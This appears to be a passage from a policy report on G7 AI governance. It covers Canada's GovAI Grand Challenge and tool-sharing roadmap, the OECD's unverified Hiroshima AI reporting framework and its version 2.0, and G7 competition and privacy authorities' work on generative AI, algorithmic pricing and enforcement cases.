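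No member reported a national policy for auditing government AI. This is a serious gap, because the accuracy of a risk questionnaire depends on the department that fills it in. An outside auditor could check the answers against the system's decisions.

### Canada's network of officials and its competition

Canada wanted to become a leader in government AI, according to The Logic's *Canada wants to be the world's government AI lab* (2025). Under the Kananaskis leaders' statement, Canada was to organise a Grand Challenge with "Rapid Solution Labs", a network of officials, a roadmap for expanding successful projects and a catalogue of tools that governments could share.

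The G7 AI Network, or GAIN, came first. It brings together the officials responsible for AI adoption in each member government and the EU, and Canada chairs it. The network met four times between 10 September and 5 November 2025, according to *G7 AI Network*, a page on GCcollab, the Canadian government's collaboration site. Its members were to publicise the competition in their own countries, exchange lessons and suggest tools for the catalogue.

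The leaders had promised a series of labs, but the labs turned out to be a single online competition with four problems, which ran from 17 November to 1 December. One problem was to improve communication with people who have different needs and abilities. Another was to anticipate future needs and allocate resources.

Individuals and teams from G7 and EU countries could enter, including students, researchers, companies and public servants. Canadian federal employees could take part but not receive money, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 GovAI Grand Challenge*. Japan set stricter conditions for its entrants. The Digital Agency's *We posted the outline of the hackathon* (2025) asked for teams of four with at least one engineer and one English speaker.

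Screeners from each country reviewed the entries first, and expert panels then judged those that remained, according to The Closure Letter's *Submission to the G7 GovAI Grand Challenge* (2026). The account is by an unsuccessful entrant who disputes how Canada handled the process.

The prizes were small. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Launch of the G7 GovAI Grand Challenge* (2025) offered up to CAD 100,000 in total, enough for ten awards of CAD 10,000. The secretariat, which oversees the administration of Canada's federal government, received more than 100 entries and chose seven, so it committed at most CAD 70,000. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding* (2026) describes the winning proposals, which would:

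1. help people complete government forms;
2. assist experts with analytical work;
3. speed up routine tasks in hospitals;
4. combat financial misinformation on social media;
5. analyse public debate across different platforms;
6. monitor the condition of infrastructure to plan its maintenance;
7. find and remove bias in government communications.

The winners came from several countries. Canada's public grant records include agreements titled *G7 AI Rapid Solutions Labs*, worth CAD 10,000 each, with recipients in Edmonton, Munich and Battle, England. Sowa (2026) told colleagues in *AI Grand Challenge Awards* that Permion, an American company, also won a grant.

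The grants were for further development, and the three agreements ran only from 24 to 31 March 2026. CAD 10,000 is a reasonable reward for a prototype, but it would pay for perhaps a few weeks of a developer's time. A government would have to spend much more on testing and security before it let the public use the result. The Canadian organisers had said that a proposal might "eventually" go into use in a G7 country, but their announcement of the winners does not mention any government that planned to use one.

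The leaders had asked ministers to explore investments in language models and digital infrastructure for government. Such investments could have provided more money. The G7 ministers did not mention any in their December declaration from Montréal, but they had begun to discuss how to measure the effects of government AI on communities.

### Moving a tool to a second country

ReadyForm AI, one of the winning entries, helps to explain why sharing is difficult. It is a browser extension for people with poor sight, built by three graduate students and described in the University of Alberta's *UAlberta Computing Science Students Win G7 GovAI Challenge* (2026). When someone opens a government form, the extension displays it in high contrast and a voice assistant goes through the questions. The software then enters the person's spoken answers in the right format. It works in all the official languages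 of the G7 countries and can run entirely on a government's own servers.

Neither the announcement of the winners nor Canada's directory of shareable tools gives an example of a tool that one member government has adopted from another. The remaining steps for ReadyForm AI are therefore hypothetical.

An Italian agency that wanted an AI tool used by a Canadian department would first have to find it. G7 leaders had promised a catalogue of open-source and shareable tools, but the Government of Canada's *G7 AI Solution Directory*, published on 31 March 2026, is a list of links to six other catalogues. None of the six is a national catalogue from Italy, Japan or the United States. The German one is in German, and the French one was still under development. Canada's register covers AI systems that its government uses or has used, whether or not they are available to others.

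Canada counts the directory as fulfilling the leaders' promise. That is generous, because an official looking for a form-filling tool would still have to search each catalogue separately. Officials do need something better. In GovInsider's *AI Navigator helps public officers find global government projects*, Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, which runs a learning network for public servants, says of such projects that "nobody can see them all in one place". Apolitical has an interest in saying so, since it offers its own searchable collection of more than 300 projects from 40 countries.

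Once the Italian officials had found the tool, they could use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector* (2026), a 13-page checklist for reusing a system in another organisation. GAIN helped develop the checklist, which has five stages, from defining the problem to renewing the system or shutting it down. The table applies some of its checks to the example.

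| Obstacle | Check in the roadmap | What the Italian agency would face |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Identify legal requirements; assess effects on privacy | Canada's assessment would not prove that the tool complied with EU law |
| Language | Find out what users need; test with a small group | The assistant speaks Italian, but someone would have to test it on Italian forms |
| Data | Decide who is responsible for the data and how long to keep them | Forms can contain details of income or health, and the tool also handles voices |
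| Security | Identify risks; test the system beyond the first users | The extension opens secure documents, so specialists would have to inspect it closely |
| Purchasing | Decide whether a new tender is necessary; check that the supplier can cope | Three students could not easily support a national service |
| Money | Agree who pays | The software might be free, but servers, training and repairs would not be |

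Security could be the hardest of these. ReadyForm AI's voice comes from Qwen3-TTS, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Running it on Italian servers would keep people's answers in Italy, but a cautious security agency might still want a different model, and the developers would then have to test the assistant again.

The roadmap is useful mainly for its advice to measure how well the existing process works before introducing AI, and to set a standard the new system must meet before everyone uses it. If INPS had published such figures for its email software, other agencies could judge whether to copy it. The roadmap also suggests that managers consider making a tool compulsory to increase its use. This is risky, since staff may be avoiding the tool because it does not work.

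### Public purchasing under the French presidency

The digital ministers gave government AI much less attention in 2026. Their Paris declaration, G7 (2026), does not mention GAIN, the directory or the roadmap, although Canada had published the last two only two months earlier. The ministers recognised that governments can speed up adoption through "AI procurement guidelines", which private companies could also consult. They said the guidelines should support transparency, fair purchasing and accountability, but did not promise to write common ones.

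They also took note of the OECD's continuing work on the role of public purchasing in government AI. The reference appears in the declaration's section on energy and natural resources, at the end of a sentence about measuring the resources that AI models use.

Purchasing deserves attention because governments buy much of their AI from companies and have the most influence over a supplier before they sign a contract. The contract can require test results, access for auditors, control over the government's data and a way to change supplier later. Once an agency depends on a system, it may have to pay extra for any of these or go without. Common G7 contract terms would especially help smaller agencies, which have few specialists to negotiate with large technology companies.

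### Efficiency and the cost of wrong decisions

The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* argues for using AI in government because software can take over routine work and leave public servants more time for complicated cases. It adds that faster analysis can lead to better-informed decisions. The argument is good for a task like sorting email, because someone can forward a message that the software sends to the wrong office.

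Mistakes do much more harm when software helps decide whether someone has committed fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system make fraud findings without human review. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of them and found 93 percent were wrong. By then, people had faced demands for repayment and penalties of up to four times the sum in dispute. The system was not advanced AI, but a more capable model could cause the same harm if nobody checked its findings.

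In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It chose which families to investigate partly by using a model that scored applications for risk and used nationality as a factor. Software was only part of the cause. Dutch law was also harsh, and officials often ignored parents' explanations. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

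Some uses in the toolkit resemble the Dutch one. Canada's immigration department, for instance, has a tool that looks for patterns in past fraud cases and flags new applications that match them. The patterns may be "objective, fact-based", as the OECD and UNESCO describe them, but if officers used to check applicants from some countries more often than others, they would have found more fraud there, and the tool could learn to repeat the imbalance. Officers still make the decisions but, like the judges in Pope Francis's example, they may simply follow the software.

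The toolkit describes examples of AI used against fraud and corruption in government as limited and their financial return as unclear. It also says that concerns about privacy or discrimination can be a good reason not to use AI for a task. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, as it does software for managing workers, and requires an assessment of how the benefits systems affect fundamental rights.

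Canada's roadmap calls for human oversight and checks on how a system treats different groups, which might have exposed the Dutch problem earlier. But none of its steps gives people a way to appeal a decision.

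## Voluntary risk reporting by AI developers

Through its Reporting Framework, the OECD publishes developers' own accounts of how they follow the Hiroshima code. It published the first accounts, from 19 organisations, in April 2025, and the first under a revised version of the framework, from 31 organisations, in October 2026. The OECD does not check whether the accounts are true.

### From the pilot to the first reports

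Italy's presidency had inherited the job of monitoring the code, and G7 officials passed that job to the OECD after the Trento meeting of March 2024. Twenty organisations in 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI. The OECD used their answers only to improve the questions.

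The OECD's draft *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) followed the code's 11 headings in order. Above the questions on testing, the OECD printed the code's full list of severe risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. It then asked how each organisation identified those risks.

After the pilot, the G7 wanted to streamline the text and avoid duplicating other reporting schemes. The final version has 39 questions in seven sections:

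1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and securing information;
3. publishing information about AI systems;
4. governance and the handling of incidents;
5. labelling AI-generated content;
6. research on safety and risks to society;
7. benefits to people and the world.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* omits the list of severe risks, which was removed during editing. The first question is how an organisation classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". None of the 39 questions mentions biological weapons or self-copying models, so a company could answer them all without revealing whether it tests for either.

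The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, and 13 companies promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had reported by late April. The thirteenth, Amazon, reported at the end of October.

### How reporting works

Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that in January 2026 this rule excluded organisations in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima principles, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, and no Chinese developer has reported.

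A reporting organisation answers every question, confirms that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and submits a new report at least once a year. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but they "will not assess or verify the substance".

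The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. It tells organisations to leave out confidential and sensitive information. This is sensible, since detailed results from a test on biological weapons could help an attacker, but it means the public learns least about the most dangerous capabilities.

The "brand" that the leaders promised at Apulia became the HAIP Brand, after the initials of the Hiroshima AI Process. An OECD web page shows the name, logo and report of each organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire. The OECD states that a listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that the organisation complies with the code.

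The only penalty is removal from the web page that lists participating organisations. The OECD may remove an organisation that stops reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts against what it reported. However, if a developer reported that outside experts test every model before release and then released one without such a test, the OECD would probably not find out unless an employee or one of the testers spoke up.

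### What a reader learns from OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has some of the more informative answers. OpenAI explained that it classifies risks by scoring models for dangerous capabilities. A model that scores "High" must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it is released, and one that scores "Critical" must have them before development continues. The Hiroshima code has no such thresholds, so OpenAI's rule was stricter than the code required, and readers can later ask whether the company kept to it.

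In its answer on testing, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on GPT-4o before its release. It named METR and Apollo, two independent research organisations, as well as the American and British AI safety institutes. These claims can be at least partly checked, because the organisations could contradict them and OpenAI publishes some of their findings.

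Other parts of OpenAI's report are much harder to check. OpenAI itself decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and its answer on thresholds includes no model's score. The company chose GPT-4o as an example, so that example is weak evidence of how thoroughly it tested its other models. OpenAI also wrote that findings from these tests "often lead to" changes such as retraining, but that answer includes no example of a change or a delayed release.

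In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answered a question about how it classifies risks by directing readers to the Transparency Hub, a section of its website, and it handled most of the other questions the same way. The report is 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026). The website may contain just as much detail, but a company can edit its pages at any time, so later readers may not find what was there when the company reported.

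Following such links may not give a clear answer either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies, the kind of document many of these answers refer to. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left unclear who would make the final decision.

### What analysts made of the first reports

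The OECD's review of the first 20 reports found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks (OECD, 2025). Since the review relied on the organisations' own descriptions, it is better evidence of what they were willing to publish than of how safe their systems were. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure, and that organisations often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on their practices.

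The most thorough independent study was by Bogen and colleagues at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They judged most of the answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. Many described testing programmes but rarely gave figures such as error rates.

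The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller ones, although they had more staff to write the answers. The questions were part of the problem, because many could be answered with a yes or no.

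The study discloses that Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. Its findings about the reports are easier to trust because they are not flattering to large companies.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, the day before the digital ministers met in Paris. Organisations from seven countries had tested it. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft worked in the informal task force that developed it, so at least one of the companies that answer the questions helped write them.

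Each organisation now states whether it builds models, builds applications on them or only uses AI, and the form marks which questions suit each role. Most questions start with tick boxes, followed by written answers. The OECD wanted to make reporting easier for small firms, some of which had struggled with questions about training data and models they had bought from someone else.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also restores some of the severe risks. Its first question includes a box for organisations that require extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and "dangerous advanced autonomy". In a follow-up question, organisations explain how they decide when a severe risk becomes unreasonable. Those without formal thresholds may describe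 their decision process instead.

Three other additions matter for frontier models. Organisations must explain who can approve a model's release and what evidence that approval requires. They are asked whether any government AI safety institute takes part in their testing. Those that build or use AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, must state whether they restrict what the agents can do, log the agents' actions and have a way to interrupt them.

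The boxes make it much easier to compare developers, for example by whether they claim to use independent testers. But a company can tick that box after one afternoon of outside testing or after six months of it, so the written answers still matter. Bogen and colleagues had also wanted organisations to state which parts of a report an outsider had audited, who had done the audit and what they had found, but version 2.0 has no such question.

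### Who has reported and who has not

The list published by OECD (2026) contains 56 organisations that had pledged to complete a report. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the number of pledges as 57. Sixteen of the organisations on the OECD list, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had already reported under the first version. When version 2.0 came out, Tunisie Focus, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, described all 56 as new companies that had joined the Hiroshima process, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon.

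The table separates the pledges from the reports, using the register of reports kept by the OECD.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | First reports under version 1 |
| End of 2025 | 25 | All reports under version 1 |
| 28 May 2026 | 56 | Pledges to report under version 2.0 |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 | First reports under version 2.0 |
| End of November 2026 | 35 | All reports under version 2.0 |

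The OECD had encouraged the 56 organisations that pledged to report to do so by 1 September, but only 21 had reported by the end of November. The other ten in the October publication, including Anthropic, had not been on the list of pledges.

Mistral AI, the leading French developer of language models, pledged in May but has not reported. Amazon has not renewed its October 2025 report, which is now more than a year old. Meta and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, have neither pledged nor reported. Meta's absence matters because outsiders can download and modify many of its models, which makes careful testing before release especially valuable.

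The growth since 2025 has come mostly from organisations that do not build frontier models. Nine of the 31 organisations in October were French, compared with none in the first publication, and they include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. A South Korean school has reported twice. Such reports may help other users of AI manage it well, but they reveal little about the risks the G7 wrote the code to address. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, is a more relevant newcomer.

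### Whether self-reporting changes anything

The main criticism is that companies can describe themselves as they like, with no audit and hardly any penalty. Careful developers would probably have tested their models anyway, while careless ones can write in general terms or, since reporting is voluntary, decline to report. On this view, the framework mostly gives companies good publicity for things they were already doing.

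Bogen and colleagues accept that public reporting is unlikely to be enough on its own, but argue that other people can use the reports. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could compare how each handles security flaws, and a researcher could spot a developer that doesn't take a precaution most others do. Governments could favour companies with good reports when they buy AI or fund projects. Writing the report may also help a company discover that nobody is responsible for a particular risk.

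This kind of pressure works only if comparison can make some companies look worse than others, which companies have reason to resist. Bogen and colleagues summarise interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participants objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped develop the original framework had submitted a report.

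So far the critics have the better case, because the benefits of outside pressure are still mostly hypothetical. The first reports were too uneven to compare. Version 2.0 has been in use for only six months, but it makes it easier to test whether outside pressure works. For example, if a government refused to buy from a developer that left the box for independent testing empty, the report would have had an effect.

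The framework may gain more readers in government, since the French chair's statement of October 2026 names it among the existing work that members could use on frontier models, according to 春夏冬. For now, few people are in a position to apply pressure. In a survey by Bogen and colleagues of people who already worked on AI, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

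## Competition and data-protection authorities on generative AI

Two groups of G7 regulators have worked on generative AI since 2023: competition authorities, which enforce laws against cartels and the abuse of market power, and data-protection authorities, which enforce privacy law. Unlike G7 leaders, these authorities can investigate companies, and many can impose fines or order changes to a product. Their powers come from national or EU law, and the groups' joint statements do not extend them.

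The authorities' powers also differ. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law, while the US Justice Department has to persuade a court. Privacy authorities in the EU can fine a company up to 4 percent of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. When Canada hosted the privacy authorities in 2025, its Privacy Commissioner could investigate, recommend changes and go to court, but could not fine a company under the main federal privacy law for businesses.

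The joint statements are still of some use because the authorities deal with the same few companies, which can learn from a statement what several authorities are likely to look into. The table lists the main meetings on AI. The competition entries up to 2025 follow the University of Toronto's *Ministerial and Other Meetings*.

| Date | Authorities | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Data protection | Tokyo | Statement on generative AI |
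| November 2023 | Competition | Tokyo | Communiqué on digital competition |
| October 2024 | Competition | Rome | Communiqué, mainly on AI |
| October 2024 | Data protection | Rome | Statements on trustworthy AI and on children |
| June 2025 | Data protection | Ottawa | Statement on responsible innovation and children |
| October 2025 | Competition | Ottawa | Collection of national measures and an OECD note on pricing software |
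| December 2026 | Competition | Paris | Summit on key inputs into AI |

### The Rome communiqué on competition in AI

The competition authorities took their first common position on generative AI in Tokyo in 2023, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. Italy made AI the main subject the following year. Its competition authority, the AGCM, hosted 35 delegates from all seven countries and the European Commission on 3 and 4 October 2024, according to its *G7 Competition* (2024). The US Federal Trade Commission says that Lina Khan, then its chair, was among the officials who issued the communiqué.

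Much of the communiqué concerns the specialised chips, data, computing capacity and skilled staff that a company needs to build a large model. The authorities feared that a few firms could control these and use them against competitors. For example, a cloud company that also sells a chatbot could charge a rival chatbot's developer more for computing, or make it wait longer for the newest chips.

Partnerships between large technology firms and AI start-ups were another concern. Training a frontier model costs far more than most start-ups can raise elsewhere, so they may need a cloud company's investment to compete. But the investor may also gain influence over the start-up, or have less reason to build a competing model.

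Merger law has so far been a poor tool for dealing with such partnerships. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed five of them between 2024 and March 2025, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and stopped none. It decided that four did not qualify for investigation under the merger rules, in some cases because the investor did not have enough influence over the start-up. The fifth was Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer. The CMA decided that this counted as a merger but cleared it because it expected little harm to competition. The decision established that a large firm cannot always avoid merger control by hiring a team instead of buying the company.

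The authorities also worried that companies could use algorithms to coordinate prices, and they considered copyright, privacy and the reliability of information. They promised vigorous and timely enforcement. They were more cautious about new legislation, agreeing only that rules written for AI "may help" to make systems safe and trustworthy. They did not set a market share at which they would act or plan a joint investigation.

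### How pricing software can raise prices without an agreement

Canada chose algorithmic pricing as the main subject of the next summit, held in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025. In the simplest cases, competitors use software to carry out a price-fixing agreement that is illegal with or without the software. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a note written for the summit, describes sellers of posters on Amazon in Britain and the United States who agreed not to undercut one another and programmed their software accordingly.

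The harder cases involve no agreement. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each pay €1.50 a litre for fuel, and together they sell 10,000 litres a day. At equal prices, each sells 5,000 litres. If one is cheaper, it sells 9,000 litres and the other sells 1,000. For simplicity, the example assumes that drivers buy the same total amount at any of the prices below.

| Prices | First station's daily profit | Second station's daily profit |
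|---|---|---|
| Both charge €1.60 | €500 | €500 |
| Both charge €1.70 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| First cuts to €1.66; second stays at €1.70 all day | €1,440 | €200 |
| First cuts to €1.66; second matches within minutes | About €800 | About €800 |

If the second station's manager changes prices by hand once a day, the first station can earn an extra €440 by cutting its price from €1.70 to €1.66 in the morning, so the high price is hard to sustain. If software matches the cut within minutes, the first station earns about €200 less than before, so it has no reason to cut.

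Software also makes it cheap to be the first to raise prices. Suppose two stations both charge €1.60 and the first goes up to €1.70. It loses customers until the second follows, but if that takes ten minutes, it loses only about €2. The second station's software will probably match the increase, because the station earns €1,000 a day at the higher price and €900 if it stays at the lower one. Drivers then pay €1,000 a day more in total, even though the owners have never spoken to each other.

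There is evidence of this effect in real markets, even though they have more stations and drivers can go elsewhere or drive less. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it. If the software had only helped owners forecast demand, a station's margin should have risen even when it was the only adopter.

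Competition law in the G7 countries generally prohibits agreements and other forms of coordination between firms, but allows a firm to watch a rival's public prices and respond sensibly, as each station's software does. A ban on fast responses could also do harm, because the software can pass on a fall in wholesale prices within minutes.

Authorities have a stronger case when competitors use the same supplier of pricing software. If two competing stations gave one company their confidential sales figures, and it used them to recommend prices to both, the supplier could coordinate the stations without any direct contact between them. The French and German authorities concluded in a 2019 joint study that firms may be breaking the law if they know of a common pricing strategy or could reasonably have foreseen it. Japan's authority has considered the situation in which users don't know. The supplier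 itself might then be liable for monopolisation if it provides most of the pricing software in the market.

In a case close to the petrol example, Canada's Competition Bureau obtained a court order in 2024 to advance an inquiry into Kalibrate, which gives petrol stations pricing advice and information about their competitors, according to the G7 competition authorities' *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025). Italy's competition authority was studying pricing algorithms in the airline industry under a newer law that lets it impose remedies after a market study. This is a promising approach to algorithmic pricing without an agreement between companies, because the authority can change how a market works without first proving a cartel.

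The OECD found only a limited number of algorithmic pricing cases in the G7 by mid-2025, most of them under established legal theories such as price-fixing. Paul, Weiss' *Algorithmic Pricing and Antitrust Risk* (2025), a law firm's memo to clients, described the United States as the exception. In November 2025 the US Justice Department settled its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords and which it had accused of using competing landlords' confidential data. Under the settlement, the software may not use such data to recommend current rents, and RealPage may train its models only on confidential data at least a year old. RealPage paid no fine. These terms would not affect software that uses only public prices, as in the example of the two petrol stations.

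The Ottawa summit ended without a communiqué like those of Tokyo and Rome. It is unclear whether American officials attended. Competition Bureau Canada's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025) lists delegates from the EU and every G7 country except the United States, and its photograph of the heads of delegation includes no American. But the CMA's *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025) reports that every member was represented. The host's list is more specific and probably right. The US government had shut down on 1 October because Congress had not passed a budget, which could explain an absence even if there was no disagreement over policy. Both American authorities still contributed to the compendium.

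### Chips, electricity and the Paris summit

France's Autorité de la concurrence and the economy ministry's directorate for competition and consumer affairs hosted a summit in Paris on 4 December 2026 on the same inputs that had worried the authorities in Rome.

The French authority had already added electricity and land to the usual list of inputs. Its December 2025 study, which Cousin (2026) summarises in *French Competition Authority's New Thinking On How The Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a new data centre in a congested area may wait five to seven years for a grid connection. A large company could keep competitors out by reserving more capacity than it needs. It could also obtain long-term power contracts on terms that smaller firms cannot get. The study gives competition authorities a reason to examine deals they would once have left to energy regulators.

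The authority then looked at the market for AI agents, whose suppliers need a model, good data and enough computing power to run the model for their users. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the world market in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. A large share is not illegal, and three strong competitors may be enough to keep prices down. But people increasingly start looking for information and products through agents, so an agent's developer can influence which shops a user sees when she asks it to find a pair of shoes.

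### Competition cases against Google and Meta

In March 2024 the French authority fined Google €250 million in a long dispute with news publishers. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Competition guiding principles* explains that Google had used the publishers' articles to train Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, without telling them or giving them an effective way to refuse. The fine was for breaking several promises Google had made to the authority in 2022, so it does not set a price for training on news. The case does suggest that binding promises are useful, because the authority could punish Google for its treatment of publishers without first deciding whether copyright law allows AI training.

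Italy has the clearest example of fast AI enforcement. In July 2025 the AGCM opened an investigation into Meta for building its assistant, Meta AI, into the messaging service WhatsApp. *Dall'ibridazione regolatoria alla leale collaborazione* (2026) sets out the AGCM's theory that Meta was using its power in one market to impose its product in another. Meta then decided to exclude rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. The AGCM held a hearing on 16 December, less than two weeks after the European Commission opened a parallel case, according to Anagnia's *Indagini AGCM e Commissione europea su Meta* (2025).

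On 22 December the AGCM ordered Meta to suspend the exclusion while the investigation continued. Such an interim order is meant to prevent damage that a later decision could not repair, for instance if users became so used to Meta AI that rivals could not win them back. It does not establish that a company has broken the law.

Italy's competition authority told parliament that it closed its own case in May 2026 because the Commission had since imposed interim measures for the other EU countries and taken over the whole investigation (AGCM, 2026). It also claimed credit for preparing the way. The timing supports that claim, since Italy had opened its case months before the Commission did. But EU competition law obliges the two to coordinate, so they would have cooperated even if the G7 had never discussed AI.

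### The data-protection statements

The privacy authorities acted before the competition authorities. They met in Tokyo in June 2023, three months after Italy forced ChatGPT offline within its borders, and issued a statement whose main point was that existing privacy law applied to generative AI. Developers needed legal authority to use personal data, had to protect it against attacks that extract it from a model, and should let people exercise their rights over it.

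In Rome in October 2024, the data-protection authorities argued for their own role in supervising AI. Many AI systems use personal data, and the authorities already had independence, legal powers and experience with complaints. They also had an institutional interest in the argument, since governments were then deciding which bodies should enforce new AI rules. The argument is still reasonable, because a new regulator would need years to gain similar experience.

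The data-protection authorities' second Rome statement covers AI systems that make decisions about children, the use of children's data in training, and toys and chatbot companions that could manipulate children who see them as friends. The authorities asked developers to assess these risks beforehand and to put the child's best interests first. They addressed children again in Ottawa in June 2025, in a statement that presented privacy as a condition of responsible innovation. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the digital ministers had also taken up the protection of minors online by May 2026.

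### Training data, individual rights and privacy by design

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has largely kept, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One is consent, but a developer training a model on billions of web pages cannot ask everyone mentioned on them, so most developers rely on another, "legitimate interests". To use this ground, they must have a lawful purpose, the data must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

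The last part of the test is the most contested. Someone who posted a photograph of a family party in 2009 could hardly have expected a company to train a model on it. But one post makes almost no difference to a finished model, which will usually not reproduce it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities and takes part in the G7 group, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify training, but left this to be assessed case by case. In May 2025 a court in Cologne applied the test and refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object.

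Canadian law relies more heavily on consent, with exceptions. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an American company usually needs no specific legal basis to collect public data. The joint statement's phrase "legal authority" covers all these systems, but developers cannot use it to determine whether a given dataset is lawful under any of them.

Individuals' data rights are technically difficult to apply to language models. In the EU, a person can ask a company for a copy of her data and have errors corrected or, in many cases, the data deleted. This is simple with a customer database, but a language model has no entry for each person, and what it has learned about her is spread across billions of numbers. If a chatbot wrongly tells people that a teacher has been to prison, its developer can block answers that contain the teacher's name, but the association may remain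 in the model. Retraining the model without the relevant pages would be more thorough, but the cost would be vastly disproportionate to one complaint.

This is why the authorities emphasize privacy by design, which means addressing privacy while building a system instead of after complaints arrive. A developer can remove phone numbers and medical records from the training data, exclude websites that publish personal details, and test whether the model repeats any personal data that remains. It can also switch off training on users' conversations by default. All of this is much easier before training than afterwards.

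### Privacy cases since 2023

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, has been the most active on chatbots. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not explained its use of personal data, had no legal ground for collecting so much of it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer information, a form for objecting to the use of data in training, and a question about age. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

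The Garante's case against Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, is the closest in subject to the G7 authorities' joint statement on children. The Garante blocked the app in February 2023, more than a year before the statement, because it had no real age check and gave minors unsuitable replies. In 2025 the Garante fined the American developer, Luka, €5 million.

In October 2023, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot popular with teenagers. The office thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks to them. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the office closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. This is roughly how privacy by design is meant to work, although the more thorough assessment came after the chatbot's release.

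Other authorities can sometimes deal with the same faults. According to its decision, the AGCM, which also enforces Italian consumer law, brought a case against Mistral AI for giving users too little warning that its models could make up answers. A company can add a warning much more easily than it can build a model that never invents facts about a person, but a warning doesn't help the teacher in the earlier example, who may not use the chatbot.

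These cases match well with the subjects of the joint statements, which are legal grounds, children, risk assessment and accuracy. They are weaker evidence that the G7 group influenced anyone, because nearly all rest on laws older than generative AI, and Italy acted alone against ChatGPT before the group had a position. Enforcement is also very uneven, so a chatbot that would lead to a fine in Italy may lead only to a letter from the regulator elsewhere.

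### Where American authorities diverged after 2025

The FTC represents the United States in both groups, so a change in its policy affects both. Under Khan, it supported the Rome communiqué's call for vigorous enforcement. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to review investigations begun under the previous administration and to seek changes to past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

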